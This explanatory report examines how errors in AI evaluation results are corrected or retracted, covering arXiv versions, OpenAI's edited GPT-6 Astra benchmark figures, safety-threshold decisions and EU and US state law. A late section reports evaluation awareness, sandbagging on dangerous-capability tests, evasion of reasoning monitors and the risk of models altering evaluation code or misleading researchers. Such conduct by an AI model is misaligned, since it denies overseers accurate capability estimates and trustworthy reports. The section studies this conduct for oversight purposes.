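Much AI research appears first on arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and some of it never appears in a journal. Authors can replace a paper with a new numbered version at any time, and the old versions remain public. They can also withdraw a paper, which adds a version containing only a notice and a reason, and readers can normally still open the earlier versions. This keeps the record intact, as COPE and NISO want, but no editor decides whether the reason is adequate or whether the authors should have acted sooner.

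Version numbers also don't tell readers what changed. The first version of the study by Chen and colleagues reported a near-total collapse in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers, and the revised one reported a much smaller fall on a better set of numbers. A citation without a version number could refer to either result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* handled a similar revision more clearly, by explaining why the timeout had undermined the claim about inaccessible models and withdrawing only that claim. This is in effect a partial retraction, which suits evaluation papers well because one paper often contains dozens of independent results.

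The large machine-learning conferences have few established ways to deal with errors found after a paper is accepted. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a separate track, with its own reviewing standards, for critical re-examinations of earlier papers. They argue that critics need a prominent and reputable place to publish, because peer reviewers will inevitably let some flawed papers through.

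Their sample submission criticises a paper that a leading conference selected for an oral presentation in 2025. The paper is about a method for choosing a model's next word. They re-analysed its human ratings and found that the method had no advantage over simpler ones. Critics can do this kind of work after a model has been withdrawn, as long as the original authors shared their data.

A track that rewards refutation could attract trivial complaints or encourage rivals to go after each other's work, and it would need reviewers when conferences already struggle to find enough. Critics can also already submit to the main conference or to journals, or comment publicly on a paper's review page. But a main conference that prizes novelty is poorly suited to a paper whose only contribution is showing that another paper's number is wrong, and a comment on a review page reaches few of the people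 who cite the paper.

With closed models, a critic might submit a refutation of a result that was merely superseded. Reviewers would need to check whether the critic tested the same snapshot or had evidence from the original answers. The track would also leave the original paper's status unchanged unless the conference adopted a procedure for correcting or retracting papers. Readers could then find a claim and its refutation in the same conference's proceedings with no link between them.

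### OpenAI's edits to its GPT-6 Astra figures

Company announcements have no editor in COPE's sense, and the company can change them at any time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to reconstruct a series of unannounced edits to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, took it down and later put it back. It first told Forlini that its publishing software had a bug, then that there had been an internet outage, and finally that the reason, which it could not disclose, had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Five metrics differed between the first archived copy, from 2:23 p.m., and the copy from 5:20 p.m., by which time most readers could open the page.

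The table tracks three of these metrics. The first three columns are from Forlini's account, and the last is from a copy of OpenAI's post from 5 September.

| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September, evening | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
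| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| OpenAI's own edition of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5%, with a footnote |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so the edits briefly widened its lead over both other models. All these FrontierMath percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 41 private problems in the corrected test. Fable 5.1 went from 36 problems to 32, then 34, then back to 36, while Astra stayed at 40.

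Edits also raised some scores on HealthBench Professional, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Claude Opus 5. Forlini notes that companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards, but OpenAI states in a footnote that it ran the Claude models itself here, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and used Opus 5's answers when Fable 5.1 refused. Adding those answers might explain the rise in Fable 5.1's score, but not the rise in Opus 5's.

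OpenAI cited ordinary variation, but it also told Forlini that it had "made fixes" so that the figures represented its best estimate of how the available models perform. Ordinary variation could plausibly explain why Astra's coding score moved from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it is less convincing for Fable 5.1's loss of nearly ten points. The two hallucination rates fell together by two to three points and later returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a change in grading or in the set of questions than ordinary variation. Outsiders can't check this. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card does not even give the number of questions in that test.

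The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the post gives 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results for Astra with OpenAI's tools, which were 98.6% at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high" effort. The post also states that its scores are the highest at any effort setting, so OpenAI seems to have replaced the result at one setting with the best result at any setting. If so, both figures are correct, and readers needed a label giving the effort setting rather than a correction.

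OpenAI has given two explanations for the ExploitBench figure, and they favor different numbers. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reason to prefer 5.5%. But the footnote in the post describes the 5.5% as "an artifact" of a 300-turn limit, which customers using the highest effort setting would not face, and gives 11.5% as the score "at similar settings" with fewer limits. Both explanations could be true if the two runs differed in both reasoning level and turn limit. In that case, neither figure shows how the model would perform for customers, who would have the reasoning level on sale and no 300-turn limit.

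The choice matters because Astra scored 39% on the same test, which is about seven times Sol's score if Sol got 5.5%, but only 3.4 times if it got 11.5%. The test covers just 20 software vulnerabilities, so the gap between Sol's two scores is equivalent to little more than one vulnerability.

The footnote is the closest thing in the post to a correction notice, since it gives both figures and a reason. But it has no date, and the post has no record of the other changes. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes didn't surprise him, because the checkpoint, settings and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wants companies to report what has changed when they revise a figure. Reuel and Hardy were more suspicious and raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions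 to get the highest score. A short, dated list of changes would have helped readers judge between these views, and OpenAI could have written it without running any tests.

An unmarked edit also doesn't help people who have already copied the old figure. In a later article, TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's and Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores without mentioning the different harnesses, but readers of the original may never have seen that article. NISO's two-way links are meant for this problem, and a news site or leaderboard could easily adopt them.

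### Dated notices outside journals

OpenAI had corrected a launch figure before. In August 2025, a chart in its launch video for GPT-5 showed a "coding deception" rate of 50% for the model and 47.4% for o3. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the bar for o3 was about three times as tall as the one for GPT-5. OpenAI later published a revised chart on its website, giving GPT-5 a rate of 16.5%. Since 47.4 is nearly three times 16.5, the original bars were right and only GPT-5's label was wrong. The mistake made the new model look worse than it was, so it was almost certainly clerical.

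The website had the correct figure, but the YouTube video still had the old one. A note in the video's description would have been enough, because the test results were never in doubt.

In a revised chart from the same set, OpenAI added a note that GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified came from 477 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 solved about 357 of those, so its score on the full test could be anywhere from 71.4% to 76%, depending on the other 23. It would have needed to solve at least 16 of them to stay ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. The 74.9% was not wrong, but the claim to first place needed the note because the missing tasks could have changed the ranking.

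METR keeps a dated list of updates on its time-horizon page. The entry for 3 March 2026 reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." METR plainly admits an error here, which OpenAI did not do in its edits to the Astra post, but it omits the old figures, the affected models and the size of the change. Readers had to go to METR's separate analysis to learn that some horizons had fallen by up to 20%. The list also has no entry for the move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January, although that changed some estimates by much more.

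The entry for 8 May resembles an expression of concern. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No figure was shown to be wrong, but readers learned which ones to treat with caution.

System cards can carry dated corrections too. Less than three weeks after the edits to the launch post, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores, dated the revision 22 September, and attributed it to a misconfiguration that it did not describe. The company can evidently correct the record this way when it chooses to.

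A complete notice can be short. For Heron 2, it might read: "5 May 2026. We have changed the score of the 20 February snapshot from 75% to 78%. Our checker had wrongly rejected 12 programs because of stray spaces. We re-marked the stored programs and did not run the model again. Heron 2 now ranks third instead of fifth." COPE also allows a retraction notice to name the person who raised the concern, with their permission, and publishers of evaluations could do the same.

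### Matching the notice to the fault

The table below pairs each common fault with the evidence that remains. Entries marked "Rule" come from COPE's guidance for journals or Inman's summary of it, and those marked "Inference" extend the same reasoning to evaluation results.

| Fault | If the records survive | If the records are lost | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | Correction | Expression of concern, unless another source gives the right figure | The test was sound and only the report of it was wrong | Rule for small errors; inference when records are lost |
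| Wrong answer key | Correction with re-marked scores | Correction stating the largest possible effect | The model's answers are still valid evidence | Inference |
| Faulty task | Correction with the task removed, or a new run on a repaired task | Correction stating the limit; retraction of any conclusion that the limit can't support | An answer to a bad question can't show how the model would answer a good one | Inference |
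| Wrong version named | Correction of the name | Expression of concern | The score may be right, but nobody knows which model it describes | Inference |
| Misconduct | Retraction if the evidence is clear | Expression of concern while the evidence is inconclusive | Readers can't trust figures that the tester may have invented | Rule |
| Model updated | Dated label, no correction | The same | The result still holds for the version tested | Inference |
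| Model withdrawn | Note on availability, no correction | The same, plus an expression of concern if credible doubts already exist | Losing the model is not evidence of an error | Inference, except that COPE allows an expression of concern when information is missing |

The size of an error can matter more than its type. If the answer key is wrong for one question in a 400-question test, a routine correction is enough, even if nobody kept the model's answers, because the error can change the score by at most a quarter of a percentage point. If the key is wrong for 100 questions and there are no answers to re-mark, the correct score for a model reported at 75% could in principle be anything from 50% to 100%. A correction notice could not include a useful figure, so the publisher should retract the claim that the model scored about 75% on a sound version of the test. It would still be true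 that the model's answers matched the old key 75% of the time.

Publishers can also limit a retraction to one conclusion. If re-marking changes two models' scores by a point each and reverses their order, the publisher should correct the scores and retract the sentence "Heron 2 is the best model". Similarly, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro without declaring every published score false.

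When a published result names the wrong version of a model, the right notice depends on whether the tester knew. COPE lists deception and other kinds of misrepresentation as grounds for retraction, so deliberately passing off one version's score as another's belongs in the misconduct row. The Llama 4 Maverick case is hard to place because the note to Meta's chart partly disclosed the difference between the versions. Without clear evidence of intent, a prominent correction beside the claim seems better.

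Misconduct is the only fault that a successful re-run doesn't fix. If a tester invented a score of 75% and someone else later measures 75%, the invented score should stay retracted and the new measurement should be published separately. The lost-records column needs care here, because a dishonest tester has a motive to lose the records. COPE's rule still requires clear evidence before a retraction, but an editor can consider whether the tester had promised to keep the answers and whether their account of the loss makes sense. Nobody can repeat the test because the provider retired the model, but that doesn't explain why the tester has no copy of the answers.

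## What follows when a safety decision rested on the result?

A developer may use a test result to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. If the score was wrong, customers may be using a model with too little protection or more than it needs. A notice to readers is then not enough, because the developer also has to reconsider the decision.

### From a score to a release

Large developers publish safety frameworks that set their rules in advance. A framework names kinds of danger, such as help with biological weapons, and gives each a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. If a model scores below the threshold in testing, the developer takes this as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability and releases it with the lighter safeguards.

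According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as quoted by thezvi, both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry under the company's Preparedness Framework. Only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Errors that make a model look weaker than it is matter most when the model was judged to be below a threshold. If OpenAI underestimated Astra's cyber ability, the classification would not change, because Critical is already the top level. But if it underestimated Sol's ability at self-improvement, Sol may lack safeguards that the framework requires. Either model may also lack required safeguards if OpenAI underestimated its ability in biology, where both were judged to be below Critical.

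The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a similar process in its chapter on safety and security. Developers who sign it define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

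### When 46% becomes 43% to 55%

Suppose the developer of the invented Heron 2 also gave it 200 tasks in planning cyberattacks. The developer's framework requires a filter and vetted access for any model that solves at least half. Heron 2 solved 92, or 46%, so the developer released it without either. Three months later, an engineer discovered that a faulty test server had crashed during 18 runs, which were counted as failures, and had shown the model the solution in 6 others.

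| Runs | Number | Counted as | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected, task solved | 86 | Solved | Solved |
| Unaffected, task not solved | 90 | Failed | Failed |
| Server crashed | 18 | Failed | Unknown |
| Server showed the solution | 6 | Solved | Unknown |

The model's score would be between 86 out of 200 (43%) and 110 out of 200 (55%), depending on how many of the 24 affected tasks it could have solved. Evaluators can use stored transcripts to identify the affected runs, but they would need to rerun those tasks to find out what the model would have done.

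The two ends of the range are not equally likely. Heron 2 solved 48.9% of the 176 unaffected tasks. If it had the same chance of solving each of the other 24, its expected overall score would be about 49%, and it would have a little under a one-in-four chance of reaching 50%. This estimate is rough because servers may crash more often during long tasks, which are probably harder.

The original decision also rested on weak evidence. With 200 tasks, the usual 95% margin is about 7 points either side, so a score of 46% did not convincingly show that the model was below 50%. If the developer had set a safety margin of 7 points, it would have added the safeguards to any model that scored 43% or more, and the server fault would not have affected the release.

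### What the developer should do next

If Heron 2 is still in use, the developer can re-run the 24 tasks on the same snapshot, perhaps within a day. Whether to add the filter in the meantime depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, H the expected damage from a day without safeguards it needs, and C the cost of a day with safeguards it doesn't need. Adding them at once makes sense if

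pH > (1 − p)C

If p is 0.23, H has to be more than about 3.3 times C. That condition seems easy to meet for a model that might help with serious cyberattacks. The developer's notice should give the range, state that the release decision relied on the old score, and describe the temporary measures.

The Code also requires signatories to act if they no longer judge a model's risks acceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they soon won't. This may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Signatories must then add safeguards as needed and repeat the assessment.

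If the developer has already withdrawn Heron 2, it has no customers to protect, but the stored weights could still be stolen. The Code's security duties for a model last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and the level of protection must reflect the model's capabilities. A company that preserves its old weights, as Anthropic has promised to do, may therefore need to guard them better after a correction. It can also re-run the 24 tasks, which outsiders can't. Deleting the weights would end both the security duty and any chance of a re-test, so a developer that deletes them should publish the range permanently and retract the claim that Heron 2 was below the threshold. If Heron 2 was an open-weight model, withdrawing it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

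The fault can also affect a model that never used the faulty server. Suppose the developer released Heron 3 after a short set of tests, on the grounds that it was no more capable than Heron 2 and that Heron 2 was safe enough. The comparison may still hold, but it no longer shows that Heron 3 is safe enough. The developer needs to test Heron 3 directly against the threshold.

Under the Code, a signatory can use this kind of comparison to skip some work, such as independent outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. Closed models in Siddiqui's list of retirements had a median life of about 16 months, so the newer model could spend more than a third of its time on the market without the full assessment. The separate duty to keep risks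 acceptable has no grace period, and it would be the better guide for responding to a dangerous capability.

A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without going through the Code's full assessment, if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Some of these older models were probably tested less thoroughly, so a signatory should check the original evidence before relying on them.

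### Do errors in opposite directions need the same urgency?

Suppose the server fault had produced the opposite problem, so that Heron 2 scored 54% and its correct score was between 45% and 57%. The developer would have added the filter and limited access, perhaps unnecessarily. Security researchers may then lose a useful tool, and a filter can block legitimate work. But the developer can safely keep the filter until it has re-run the tests, whereas an error that understates danger may leave people exposed in the meantime.

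Whether an incorrect score understates the danger depends on what the test measures. It does if a score for dangerous ability is too low or a refusal score is too high.

One objection is that treating the two kinds of error differently biases the published record. Suppose a developer has published 100 scores for dangerous abilities, of which ten are 5 points too low and ten are 5 points too high. The errors cancel out on average. If the developer finds and corrects all ten low scores but only five of the high ones, the average becomes a quarter of a point too high. Although each correction was right, together they make the models look more dangerous than they are. Publishing more results would not remove this bias, and someone comparing old scores with new ones could mistake the effect of extra checking for a change in ability.

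The European Commission's Code gives slightly more attention to errors that understate a model's capabilities. It calls for enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that might artificially lower capability estimates, but doesn't mention bugs that might raise them. However, its general standard requires results to be as accurate as scientifically possible, which covers both kinds of error.

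A developer should look for errors in both directions with equal care and demand the same evidence before changing a published figure, whether the error made the model seem more dangerous or safer. It can apply caution to the decision instead, by acting faster when an error may have understated danger and by allowing a safety margin when it compares the score with the threshold. Developers may have a commercial reason to look for errors that make their models seem dangerous, but nobody can tell whether extra attention to errors that make them seem safe would cancel out that bias.

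### Faults that the score can't reveal

The server fault left traces in the transcripts, but a fault is harder to find when it comes from evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a test of dangerous ability, such a model may do worse than it could, which is known as sandbagging. In a test of its conduct, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Both make the model look safer than it is, even when the answer key, harness and arithmetic are correct.

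Stored transcripts can sometimes show how much a model's behavior differs when its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 22 of 1,000 scenarios that give it an incentive to do so, or 2.2%. Its reasoning mentions a possible test in 300 of the scenarios, and it misbehaves in one of those (0.3%), compared with 21 of the other 700 (3%). The tester can report both rates, even after the model has been withdrawn.

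The 3% is not a corrected score. The scenarios the model recognised may have been the least realistic ones, which might have tempted it less anyway. It may also have recognised others without mentioning it. thezvi contends that GPT-6 Astra already did this. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, so a search of the transcripts could miss more cases of awareness in the newer model.

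OpenAI's biology results show how this affects a decision. On thezvi's reading, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for the High threshold and slightly better on those for Critical. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Two leading experts found it weak overall at thinking up threats. Thezvi suspects that the model held back on the biology tests, and he also sees signs of sandbagging in its answers to SecureBio and in some work for the UK AI Security Institute. He doubts that it has reached Critical but is not confident that it hasn't.

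Evaluators could get better evidence of sandbagging by giving the model the same tasks with and without signs that they are a test, or by fine-tuning a copy to perform as well as it can and checking whether its score jumps. The Code lists fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's full ability, and it requires signatories to minimise the risk of sandbagging. Fine-tuning a closed model requires the developer's help, and once a model has been withdrawn, only someone with the weights can do it.

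Evaluation awareness is usually a reason to qualify an old result rather than correct it, because the model did give those answers and nobody has a better figure. The conclusion drawn from the score needs more attention. If the model was holding back, "GPT-6.2 Astra is below the Critical threshold" may be false even though "GPT-6.2 Astra solved few of the Critical-level tasks" is still true. If a fine-tuned copy later passed the threshold, the developer should retract the claim about the threshold and keep the task result, with a label explaining how it tested the model.

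Signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests are not evidence that the older GPT-6 Astra does. GPT-6 Astra's results need a qualification only if there is evidence about that model itself, such as its own transcripts. Comparisons between the two are less reliable, because if GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests more often, its similar scores on most alignment tests could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use.

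In the system card, OpenAI also considers the possibility that a model used in its research might alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments. It presents this as a threat to plan for and does not report that it has happened. A sensible precaution is to store the original answers where the models doing the research can't change them, so that people can re-mark them independently.

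### Does the law require an update?

The EU's rules call for action when new evidence about a model emerges, while the three American state laws do so mainly when a model is new or modified. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. ZwillGen, a law firm, summarises California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces the history of New York's law, which the governor signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) covers SB 315, which Illinois enacted in summer 2026.

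| Rules | Dates | What calls for a new or updated report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Duties under the AI Act from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | A material change in the model or its use, or evidence that undermines the safety case |
| California, SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2026 | A new or substantially modified model |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | A new or substantially modified model |
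| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | A new or substantially modified model |

Signatories to the Code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies releasing the model and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include developments that cast doubt on whether test results apply outside the test, so strong evidence of sandbagging could require an update even if the model hasn't changed. The server fault would probably require one too, because the justification for Heron 2 relied on a score below 50%.

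The update must include a dated changelog that explains what changed and why. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For a newly discovered error, it must finish within "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office gets access within five business days of the developer confirming the update. The public may see less, because signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

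The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Finding an error in an old report does not modify the model, so it does not trigger this requirement, and the section on these reports contains no duty to reissue one when somebody discovers a mistake in it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, has almost identical wording. Both texts allow, but do not require, a developer to amend its report of a safety incident if it learns more.

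### Records for a later check

The Code comes closest to making signatories keep records that would let others repeat a test. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

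A description and five samples may not be enough to find an error. In the Heron 2 test, the server affected 24 of the 200 runs, so five runs chosen at random would have slightly less than an even chance of including an affected one. Nobody could re-mark the test from those five runs either. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but this helps only if the developer has kept the rest.

New York and Illinois require developers to keep the unredacted information for five years when they redact a published document. This covers only what was in the document, which may never have included the underlying answers. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), to keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The auditor can see the material needed to check compliance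 with the law, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report could therefore show that the developer followed its procedures without containing enough data for anyone to recalculate a score.

### When does an old mistake become a false statement?

The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The ban would not normally cover a wrong score on an ordinary coding or health test.

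The law usually protects honest mistakes. New York and Illinois exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added the same exemption to SB 53 and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The developer of Heron 2 could therefore defend its original claim that the model was below the threshold if it had tested the model with reasonable care.

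If the developer repeated the claim after finding the server fault, the exemption would be much harder to use. The outcome is less clear if the developer leaves the old system card online without a note. The New York and Illinois texts forbid a developer to "make" a misleading statement, but do not specify whether leaving one in place counts. The National Law Review describes an earlier wording of the RAISE Act that also covered knowing omissions from documents produced under the Act. The amended ban does not mention omissions.

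A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that such a ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The danger is smaller for required reports, because large developers must disclose the results of their risk assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But a cautious lawyer might advise against a voluntary correction. Legislators could remove the incentive to stay silent by requiring a dated correction and stating that publishing one promptly is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code already takes this approach to reports of serious incidents.

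### The gap after withdrawal, and the companies' own promises

These duties become weaker once a model is withdrawn. Under the Code, monitoring after release ends when the developer retires the model from the market, and the six-monthly updates cover only models still available. The duty to update a report when its justification fails has no stated end date, but it is unclear what it requires for a model that nobody can use. If a model was on the market for 16 months, the developer would have to keep its evaluation descriptions for more than eight and a half years after retirement, with no clear duty to look for errors in them. The state laws do not require a new transparency report when a model is withdrawn or when an error is found afterwards.

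A company could close the gap in its own safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's preserved weights would let it re-run a disputed safety test, and OpenAI's HealthBench revision is a precedent for dated corrections in system cards. A good framework would commit the company to re-running disputed tests and publishing dated corrections, and would specify who reopens a release decision when the result behind it no longer holds.

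If a large developer promised in its framework to correct old safety results, the promise would be enforceable under the RAISE Act. Large developers must publish their frameworks and comply with them, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The frameworks must also explain what triggers an update and how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new report. A company that made this promise would take on a legal risk that a less careful competitor could avoid, so a common rule for all large developers would probably work better than voluntary promises.
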